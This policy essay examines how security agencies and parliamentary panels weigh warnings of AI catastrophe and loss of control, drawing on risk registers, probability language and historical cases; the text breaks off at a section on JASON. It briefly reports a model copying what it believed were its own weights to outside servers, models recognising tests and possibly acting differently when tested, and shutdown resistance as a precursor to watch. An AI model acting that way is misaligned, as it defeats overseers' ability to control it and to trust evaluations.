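# How security establishments and policy panels judge warnings about AI

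## What officials are asked to judge, and by what standards

Some researchers and technology executives warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a very large scale or escape human control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced the same worry in the early decades of computing. It reached governments in the 2020s, and officials who rank dangers now have to decide whether to include this one and how high to place it.

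The security establishment and policy panels do most of the judging. The security establishment consists of a state's defence, intelligence, diplomatic and homeland-security bodies, plus the think tanks and contractors that advise them. Policy panels, such as scientific advisory groups, commissions and parliamentary committees, take evidence and report to decision-makers. Both use established tests to assess a threat and standard terms to describe its likelihood. Much of the difficulty in judging AI warnings arises because governments developed these tools for terrorists, hostile states, floods and epidemics.

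### How outside advice reaches a decision

For the US intelligence agencies, the most visible route is the Annual Threat Assessment, a public report that Congress requires by law. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, prepares it with all the agencies, and agency heads then brief Congress on it. In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the briefing gave the agencies' assessments, not her personal views (Gabbard 2026, *Opening Statement As Delivered*). An outside researcher who wants to influence the report has to convince an analyst first.

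Legislatures also hold hearings, run inquiries and employ research staff. The House of Lords Library, for example, has told members of the UK's upper house that experts have identified theoretical routes to loss of control of AI, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain. A legislature can also order a department to investigate a risk. In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess such risks. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote the study for the department at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government.

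Defence departments commission studies from the same sort of contractor and appoint boards of outside scientists and executives. In a national security council, a president or prime minister meets the senior officials responsible for defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Its members mostly work from papers that departments and council staff have prepared, so they usually hear an outsider's argument second-hand.

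In the UK, each government department assesses the risks in its area, and panels of outside experts then challenge the result. Officials drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data for the government's *National Risk Register 2023*, the public version of a classified assessment. The experts could point out gaps and inconsistent scores, but the departments remained responsible for the entries.

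### The dangers and their names

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its glossary as a hypothetical AI system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all such tasks. Both are levels of capability rather than threats in themselves, but they could make the threats below more likely or more severe.

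Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when a criminal gang uses an AI model to automate its attacks on hospital computers. Officials find misuse easy to classify because there is still a culprit with a motive.

Loss of control is harder to define. A typical example is a system that copies itself to outside servers and keeps working there after its operators try to shut it down. Definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required systems to be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition is stricter and requires that regaining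 control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the stricter wording because it excludes everything short of catastrophe.

A model that ignored shutdown commands for an afternoon would arguably meet the European definition but not the 2026 one. Two officials could therefore disagree about the probability of "loss of control" simply because they have different events in mind. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. According to the same work, California's Senate Bill 53 nevertheless includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report.

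The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. In the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal law, a catastrophic incident can be one that overwhelms state and local resources. The UK threshold is more than 1,000 deaths. Willis and colleagues describe a global catastrophic risk as one involving events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. If a terrorist group used AI to design a pathogen that killed 20,000 people in one country, the attack would far exceed the UK threshold but might not count as a global catastrophe.

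Most of the research literature defines existential risk as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The definition in the U.S. Code covers only extinction. If superintelligent systems left people alive but permanently without a say in their own future, many researchers would call that an existential catastrophe, but the statutory definition would not apply.

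### The usual tests of a threat

When British officials estimate the likelihood of a malicious act such as a bombing, they weigh the attacker's intent against the attacker's capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three into a single percentage. US practice is broadly similar. The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment (2026) describes the job of intelligence as giving early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". Officials also want to know how much harm would follow, how soon, who is giving the warning, and whether anything can be done about it.

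Misuse fits these tests fairly easily, but loss of control is harder to fit, first because there is no adversary in the sense of a group with declared aims and a history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a rough equivalent. It lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opening through what it can reach and has permission to do. These correspond to capability, intent, and vulnerability.

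Officials can therefore fill in the form, but the evidence for the middle box, intent, is a problem. Analysts infer a hostile state's intent from speeches, purchases, intercepted messages and past conduct. Researchers infer a model's propensities mainly from tests, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of a model's propensities if the model may have known it was being tested.

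The second obstacle is that no past event meets the 2026 definition, so officials have no past frequency to start from. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The report's judgement will date quickly, because the report also estimated that the length of tasks AI agents could complete on their own had doubled every seven months since 2019.

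Researchers propose watching for precursors instead of relying on precedents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking behaviours such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown. This is a reasonable substitute, but a precursor is informative only if an official accepts that behaviour seen in a laboratory would also occur outside it and grow with capability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only "weak plausibility" for loss of control scenarios but still concluded that continued monitoring was justified. Governments differ on who is responsible for that monitoring. The review notes that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its remit, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on areas such as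 cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, tells analysts in its *Analytic Standards* (2015) to describe a source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias. Sources of warnings about AI are hard to judge this way. The people with the closest access to the most advanced models tend to work for the companies that sell them, and outside critics often know less about what the models can do. Either group can be accused of having an ulterior motive.

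A response is available in only some of the cases covered by the 2026 definition, which includes those where regaining control is very costly and those where it is impossible. A government can plan for the aftermath of the first kind, but it can only try to prevent the second, so emergency planners have little to put in a plan for it.

The AI section of the 2026 threat assessment deals largely with competition from China, advanced chips and military uses. It says it is essential that humans "maintain control of the machines" and mentions engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy, but it attaches no probability to either point. The document focuses mainly on the coming year. Yet it also includes a U.S. Intelligence Community projection that the number of missiles threatening the US homeland will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, so a distant threat can apparently be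 included if it has identifiable owners and can be counted.

### Words for probability, and confidence in them

Intelligence bodies assign standard phrases to ranges of probability, a practice known as estimative language. The US ranges come from the *Analytic Standards*, and the British ranges come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
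|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
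| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The two systems are close but not interchangeable. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London.

Neither the UK nor the US table contains "could" or "might", the verbs used in most warnings about AI. The UK government discourages sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they sound like judgements without being clear ones. Experiments have found that even with agreed terms, readers attach different numbers to the same phrase. The tables also make few distinctions between low probabilities. One chance in 25 and one in 100,000 are both a "remote chance" in the UK, and the US table stops at 1%. The difference hardly matters for a burglary, but it could decide whether preventing an event that might kill everyone is worth the money.

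Analytic confidence describes how sound and stable the basis for a probability estimate is, which is separate from how likely the event is. Anyone can say with high confidence, for example, that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. British analysts rate confidence high, moderate or low after looking at the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. Estimates about loss of control would probably score badly on the first and third of these, because information is limited and the subject is complex and changing fast. A low rating means that new information could move the estimate a long way in either direction, so it gives no reason to think the event improbable.

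ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because the two are easy to confuse. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, lists the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of whether analysts properly express uncertainty.

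The rules do allow for warnings about unprecedented threats. ODNI says it is particularly important to examine alternatives when an improbable event could have severe results, and tells analysts not to avoid hard judgements for fear of being wrong. Analysts must also state any assumption on which an argument depends. A paper on loss of control could meet these standards, but it would have to make clear throughout how much of its argument was assumption.

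### The scale and the clock in the UK Register

The National Risk Register scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and, separately, from 1 to 5 for impact. These are the 2023 bands, with deaths and economic cost as examples of impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
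| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

An impact score of 5 means "catastrophic", defined as more than 1,000 deaths or a cost in the tens of billions of pounds. A House of Lords committee has since applied that threshold to AI. Officials also score other kinds of harm, including damage to essential services and the environment. Only five entries were rated catastrophic in 2023, among them a pandemic and the failure of the national electricity transmission system. The scale seems not to have changed since. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, which covers the 2026 edition, gives thresholds for a "moderate" risk that match those of 2023.

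The top band of the Register's scale for deaths has no upper limit. Each step up the scale is about five times the last, so it would take roughly ten more steps to get from 1,000 deaths to the whole human population, and the Register puts all of them in one band. That is sensible for a document meant to help hospitals and power companies prepare, but the matrix cannot show why someone might care far more about extinction than about a very bad accident.

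Officials score the "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after they set aside highly unlikely variations. This keeps planners from having to prepare for, say, the most extreme flood imaginable. With AI, it may exclude the extinction risk that the warning is about, since the people who fear extinction often present it as the extreme end of a range.

A national risk register can include a new danger. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK government gives "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has yet identified, a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. Planners can reason about disease X from the many past pandemics, but for loss of control over AI they have no comparable set of past cases, or none that everyone accepts.

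Officials also estimate likelihood over a fixed period. For malicious risks, they estimate the chance of at least one occurrence within two years, and for all other risks they use five years. The UK government says it uses the shorter period because malicious threats change quickly. Suppose a threat has a 20% chance of occurring in the next 20 years, with the same risk every year. Its chance over five years is about 5.4%, which scores 4 for likelihood, while its chance over two years is about 2.2%, which scores 3. Loss of control could be classed as malicious or non-malicious because, as the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out, such scenarios range from accidental to intentional. If the danger depends on systems that nobody has built yet, most of the 20% lies in the later years and both figures fall towards zero. The trade publication Professional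 Security's *What experts say about risks* contrasts these periods with the ten-year horizon of another well-known survey of global risks.

The Register covers "acute" risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk and covers it in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. That report relies on workshops and scenarios because its compilers found probabilistic scoring less effective for long-term problems. It discusses AI misuse, bias, lost jobs and an arms race, and mentions that progress could outpace safety measures, but it does not name loss of control. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also takes a longer view, but is labelled "not a statement of policy". Officials who maintain the Register must now show how AI aggravates each acute risk, so AI still appears there, mostly as something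 that makes cyber attacks faster or cheaper.

This arrangement is defensible because the government prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts and mass casualties, and those preparations would help whatever the cause. They would help less against an AI system that was still active and working around the response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that managing loss of control could require substantial preparation while the risk is still uncertain. It calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk burdening a technology unnecessarily if they act early and allowing serious harm if they wait.

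Official standards don't settle that dilemma, so officials have to use something else to choose which warnings to pursue. They might go by the speaker's rank, a resignation that cost someone a great deal of money, or a resemblance to a danger they already know. These features make a warning seem serious, but they may or may not reflect the strength of its argument.

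## Theories and past cases of warnings heeded or ignored

Social scientists have long studied how people decide whom to believe, mostly in the context of wars, treaties and job markets. Four of their theories can be used to predict how people will respond to warnings of catastrophe from AI. Past alarms, both true and false, give some indication of how reliable those predictions are.

### How an issue becomes a security threat

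Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared calling something a security matter to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. A state representative who calls a development a security matter "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver was wary of this because people in power can easily use the label for their own purposes.

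Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a framework in their 1998 book *Security*. In it, a speaker claims that something threatens the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, quotes the book's three conditions for success. The claim should follow the "grammar of security" by talking of survival, urgency and priority. The speaker needs authority with the audience. Finally, features of the alleged threat can help or hinder the claim, and a threat such as tanks massing at a border helps it a great deal.

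Warnings about AI follow the grammar almost perfectly, but few AI researchers have standing as voices on security, and loss of control involves no object, such as a tank, that people already recognise as threatening. The theory therefore predicts that officials will accept AI as a threat most readily when a recognised security figure ties it to a recognised danger, such as a rival state. The 2026 US threat assessment fits that prediction, with its emphasis on China, chips and military uses. But the theory seems hard to refute. Stritzel complains that its founders never make clear which audience matters or when it counts as persuaded, so a supporter can explain most outcomes afterwards by picking the right audience. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives an example where the choice matters: American officials present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, but European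 firms and governments may not agree.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, assume that AI has already become a security issue in the US, the EU and China, and ask what each is trying to protect. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms tend to occur within about 15 words of each other. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones, and "stability" in the Chinese ones, where one word covers both safety and security. Neither extinction nor loss of control was among the five closest terms in any of the three. Word counts don't measure what officials believe, and much of the material concerns regulation. The European approach of certifying products before sale is also fairly ordinary politics, far from the rule-breaking that Buzan and his co-authors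 had in mind, so governments may be discussing AI in the language of security without taking exceptional measures.

A further problem with a danger to everyone is that no institution has the authority to speak for humanity. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, examined this problem in a doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He compared the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014, and concluded that states fail to act for humanity when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". On this account, a warning that AI could kill everyone tends to become a reason to build it before China does. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay, accuses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of encouraging this response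 in *Situational Awareness* (2024). A later article building on Sears, introduced in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, adds that people disagreed from the start about whether nuclear weapons were an existential threat, which helps explain why states built and kept them. Sears's conclusion rests on only three cases, one of which is still going on, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

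### Agreement among experts

Haas (1992) argues in *Introduction* that officials who understand a technical problem too poorly to tell where their own interests lie may turn to an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise in the subject. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim. Officials often ask for help only when a crisis forces them to. If members then gain positions in ministries and international bodies, their influence can last well beyond the crisis.

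Haas also offers a test for telling such a community from an interest group. The community's members would withdraw from the policy debate if they met evidence that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. The test is good in principle but difficult to apply to a forecast about systems nobody has built.

Nuclear arms control is the nearest precedent in security policy. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American epistemic community with a key role in the international development of arms control, and describes that community as several factions with common ground against their rivals. Experts apparently don't need to agree on everything to influence policy. It is harder to say how often they fail, because most of the research has concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities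 Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013).

People who warn about AI catastrophe largely share values and a policy aim, but the wider field of AI doesn't share their causal beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of cause and effect. Six speakers argue that the absence of a past catastrophe breeds complacency, so developers take too few precautions. Two speakers argue that fiction and a habit of treating robots as people have conditioned the public to be afraid. Both arguments are about why the other side is mistaken, and neither gives officials a model of the danger that both sides would accept.

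Haas's theory predicts that a minister who consults experts in this situation will find rival groups and probably choose between them on political grounds. The minister could also use the disagreement to delay a decision. Haas notes that officials sometimes use expert information to justify a "wait and watch" policy and leave the responsibility to someone else.

### Why some warnings of war persuade

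Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020), in *Warning about war*, traced some of the failure to heed warnings to the supply of warnings, and questioned the usual explanation that governments lack political will. They compared how the US, the UK, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe handled warnings about the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, had already urged researchers to separate signs of trouble from warnings. A report that militias are buying machetes is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone tells a decision-maker what is likely to follow.

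The concluding chapter of *Warning about War* identifies six main factors:

- how hard the case is to diagnose
- how much political capital is at stake
- the ability and credibility of insiders who pass warnings upwards
- the involvement of a few capable and credible outsiders
- competition from other issues
- existing policy biases

Meyer's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (King's College London, 2019) counts diplomats, country desk officers and intelligence analysts as insiders, and foreign correspondents and charity staff as outsiders.

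Many outsiders are engaged in warning about AI, but few insiders have had both technical knowledge and a minister's trust. AI's risks are also hard to diagnose and compete with wars and budgets for attention. If the six factors carry over to AI, one respected analyst inside a defence ministry might do more to get a warning heeded than another open letter. But all four conflicts in the study broke out, so it can't show whether credible insiders would also persuade a government to believe a false alarm.

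### What a costly act proves

A costly signal is an act that is credible because someone who didn't mean it would lose a lot by doing it. The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of employers who can't tell able workers from less able ones. Suppose an able worker produces 2 and a less able one produces 1. A unit of education takes half a unit of effort for the able worker and a full unit for the less able one. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

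The diploma raises pay by 1. Earning it costs less able workers *y* and able workers half of *y*. If *y* is between 1 and 2, only the able workers gain by studying, so education sorts the two groups even if it teaches them nothing. If *y* is below 1, everybody gets the diploma and employers learn nothing from it.

James Fearon applied similar reasoning to states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government can show resolve by sinking costs, for instance by mobilising troops, or by tying its hands with a public commitment that would be humiliating to abandon.

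By this logic, an official should take a researcher who gives up valuable shares to speak more seriously than one who only signed the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, since signing required little sacrifice from most signatories. A company's warnings should carry somewhat less weight if they advertise how powerful its product is. The size of the sacrifice also depends on the person. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, but at 75 he was giving up less of a career than a junior colleague would have.

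These signals help an official judge whether the person giving a warning is sincere, but not whether the warning is accurate. In 2011 some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on advertising that Judgement Day would arrive on 21 May. This was strong evidence that they were sincere, but the prediction was wrong.

### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former US National Security Council officials, proposed a practical method in their book *Warnings* (2017) to help officials find "Cassandras", experts who correctly foresee a disaster but are not believed. They studied disasters that someone had predicted, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and turned the features these cases shared into a checklist. They then looked at people whose warnings had not yet been proved right or wrong.

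One of these was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who had argued since the early 2000s that a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity. Under the book's four headings, his case in 2017 looked roughly like this:

| Heading | What an official should ask | Yudkowsky's warning in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Has it happened before? Does it sound outlandish? Is a response available? | No precedent, an extreme outcome and no agreed remedy |
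| The audience | Does anyone own the problem? Can they understand it? | No clear owner in government, and few officials with the technical background |
| The messenger | Is this a proven expert who relies on data and questions received opinion? | Self-taught, long at odds with received opinion, arguing mainly from theory |
| The critics | Are they experts? Do they have money or reputation at stake? | Many leading AI researchers, some employed by companies building AI |

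Much of the table explains why people might ignore Yudkowsky whether or not he is right. Clarke and Eddy call the tendency to dismiss things that have never happened "Initial Occurrence Syndrome." The tendency is real, but most things that have never happened aren't about to happen, so an official who treats outlandishness as a mark of a Cassandra will mistake many people whose warnings are wrong for Cassandras.

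The messenger's expertise and data bear more on whether a warning is true, and Yudkowsky's case was weakest on these. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, have since brought stronger credentials to the case. Their support should persuade an official somewhat, though they know more about how such systems learn than about what a superintelligent one would do.

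A bigger problem is that Clarke and Eddy derived the checklist from disasters that happened, so nobody knows how many false warnings would also pass it. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 warnings are true, and that the checklist flags 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It would flag 9 true warnings and 99 false ones, so only about one flagged warning in 12 would be true. These figures are invented, and the actual rates are unknown. A checklist this poor could still be worth using to decide which warnings to investigate, as long as investigating is cheap, but it would be a bad basis for spending billions or going to war.

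### The asteroid programme

Clarke and Eddy's open cases also included asteroid strikes, which governments had come to take seriously after years of ridicule. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. When astronomers suggested that it could happen again, officials and journalists tended to laugh, a reaction the astronomers called the "giggle factor". Congress nevertheless had NASA study the subject in 1990, and in 1992 a team led by the astronomer David Morrison proposed a telescope network called the Spaceguard Survey.

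Morrison and Clark Chapman then expressed the danger as an individual's risk of death, a measure that an insurer could use. In *Nature* in 1994, they estimated that an impact capable of killing about a quarter of humanity occurs roughly once in 500,000 years. That gives each person a 1 in 2 million chance of dying that way in any year, or about 1 in 30,000 over a lifetime. Their published lifetime figure for an American was higher, at about 1 in 20,000, the same as their figure for dying in a passenger plane crash.

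In July 1994 pieces of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision a year ahead, so telescopes around the world recorded the dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. That same week a House committee moved to have NASA plan a catalogue of large objects that might hit Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide within ten years, and it met that goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, which NASA missed by a wide margin. NASA's inspector general later found that annual spending on the programme had risen from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

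Congress had asked for its first study four years before the comet, and Morrison's team had a costed plan ready when the pictures arrived, so the comet doesn't deserve all the credit. This roughly fits Haas's theory, in which a shock sends officials to experts who already agree with each other.

The astronomers could also rely on undisputed physics. A stony asteroid one kilometre wide and travelling at 20 kilometres a second carries the energy of roughly 75,000 megatons of TNT, which a student can check. There is no comparable way to calculate, from an AI system's size, the damage it would do if it escaped control.

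Asteroids can also be counted. There are about a thousand near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, so NASA could tell Congress what share it had found and how many of those were on course to hit Earth. Nearly every discovery slightly lowered the estimated risk. The closest equivalent for AI is testing models for dangerous behaviour. Unlike asteroids, however, models can recognise when they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observed, and may behave differently as a result.

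The first step, searching the sky, cost a few million dollars a year and threatened no industry or army. Governments can also fund AI testing at modest cost, but the strongest measures that some researchers want, such as a halt to the most advanced training, would hurt powerful companies and might help a rival state. An AI incident might one day prompt action as the comet did, though people could dispute its meaning far more easily.

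### Nuclear winter

The warning about nuclear winter, also among Clarke and Eddy's open cases, came from distinguished scientists and was based on a physical model, but it remains in dispute. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations in *Science* showing that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight after a nuclear war and lower temperatures on land to between –15°C and –25°C. Sagan had already warned the public in a Sunday magazine.

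Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column, with no oceans to supply heat and no winds to spread it. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a three-dimensional model, found much milder cooling. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells could disrupt farming across South Asia, but the smoke stayed too low to do that. Yet from 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues, using modern climate models, found severe and long-lasting cooling even after a regional nuclear war. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory replied in 2018 that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

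In 1984 Sagan would have met most of the checklist's criteria. He was an expert with data, and many of his critics worked for the nuclear weapons establishment. Someone who trusted him on those grounds would have been misled about the effects of the Kuwait oil fires, and may or may not have been misled about those of nuclear war. Officials can use a messenger's qualities to decide whom to listen to, but they must still check each claim separately.

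The Pentagon's response to nuclear winter also shows that a security establishment can take a warning seriously without changing its policy. In a 1985 report to Congress, it accepted that nuclear winter was possible, stressed the uncertainties and concluded that the idea strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence, which were already its policy.

### Imagination before and after 9/11

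The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the government's most important failure was one of imagination. Some officials had already thought of aircraft as weapons. One of them, Clarke, who was in charge of counterterrorism at the White House and later co-wrote *Warnings*, told the commission that he had worried about an attack from the air on the 1996 Atlanta Olympics. He said he owed the idea more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from intelligence agencies.

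The 9/11 Commission wanted to make imagination a routine, even bureaucratic, exercise. It wanted analysts to think through how a surprise attack might happen, identify the signs that would precede it and collect intelligence on those signs, and it wanted the government to prepare defences against the worst possibilities. The Singapore Consensus proposes much the same approach for AI when it calls for watching for precursors of loss of control. One difference is that officials before 9/11 already knew the enemy, because al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies and a warship, but failed to imagine the method of attack, whereas officials considering loss of control would have to imagine the adversary as well.

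Thirteen months after the September 11 attacks, the US intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake by overstating a threat. Their October 2002 estimate, which used confidence language without explaining it, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

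The warning about Iraq did well on the usual tests of a threat. Iraq had a hostile leader and had used chemical weapons, and in 1991 inspectors had discovered that its nuclear programme was further along than intelligence agencies had thought. The warning was false even though it resembled known dangers, which is a reason to doubt that resemblance is a good filter. Clarke and Eddy designed their checklist for warnings that nobody wants to hear, but this one had a willing audience.

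Their questions about critics would have been more useful. The agencies' nuclear case relied heavily on Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists doubted that the tubes were for this purpose, and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement. On that question, the people who knew most about the evidence were among the least alarmed. The same check is less conclusive for AI, where highly qualified people are on both sides.

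### Do extinction warnings lower safety standards?

A warning can do harm even if officials never act on it directly. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that speculative talk of existential risk, together with talk of an arms race with China, has let AI companies and AI safety groups replace established safety standards with weaker ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

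Khlaaf and Myers West start their argument with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West observe that no government has set such thresholds for AI, so developers have in practice chosen their own.

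Khlaaf and Myers West trace the change through the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AI developers have applied the term to broad assurances, such as the claim that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying how many deaths would count or how low the probability must be. By contrast, the strictest of the four engineering levels they set out allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

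They see the same lax standards in defence. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, created to determine how to assess large AI models for military use, tested general capabilities rather than fitness for specific jobs. A unit devoted to rapid experimentation followed it. They also cite the Israeli military's use of such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite the models' known weakness in Arabic. Careful testing can seem dispensable to people who believe that losing a race to China would be a catastrophe.

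They are persuasive about terminology, because anyone can compare the developers' documents with the engineering standards. They have less evidence about causes. They quote advocates who invoke China, but they don't trace any military purchase to a warning about extinction, and armed forces have many other reasons to want AI quickly. They also quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". That counts against their explanation, since Vance seems to have wanted speed because he had dismissed the warnings.

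The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West begins by separating two claims they join together, the warning that AI could cause extinction and the arms-race argument. Many people who fear extinction from AI want its development to slow down, while the arms-race argument is for speeding it up. Sears's work does suggest that governments tend to turn the warning into an arms-race argument, so the people giving warnings need to guard against this. But Starr's threshold, taken at face value, supports the people giving warnings. If an event that would kill everyone has a probability *p* of happening each year, each person's annual risk of dying from it is also *p*. Starr's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is about a 1% chance of extinction per century. Anyone who puts the risk from AI above that should consider it unacceptable by the nuclear industry's own standard.

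Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that nobody can verify such a probability, and that a safety case built on an unverifiable number is worthless. They are right about certifying a targeting system. But intelligence analysts routinely judge dangers they can't verify and state how confident they are, so a government that ignored every unverifiable risk would be demanding stronger evidence about AI than it does about foreign armies. A defence ministry can require tests of its translation software in Arabic and also fund research on loss of control. Problems arise when someone cites the risk of losing control as a reason to skip the tests.

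## Verdicts of advisory panels and parliamentary committees

Official panels have been assessing warnings of AI catastrophe since 2016. Their reports usually list the witnesses, cite the evidence and give an agreed verdict, so outsiders can check how the panel got from the evidence to the verdict. In at least two cases, a Pentagon study and a House of Lords inquiry, the verdict is hard to reconcile with other material in the same report.

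### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, that has advised the US government on defence since 1960. In 2016 the Pentagon's research office asked it four questions about progress towards AGI. One concerned a January 2015 open letter on the benefits and pitfalls of AI, which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers had signed. The Pentagon wanted to know whether anyone could trust such systems and verify that they would do what people wanted.

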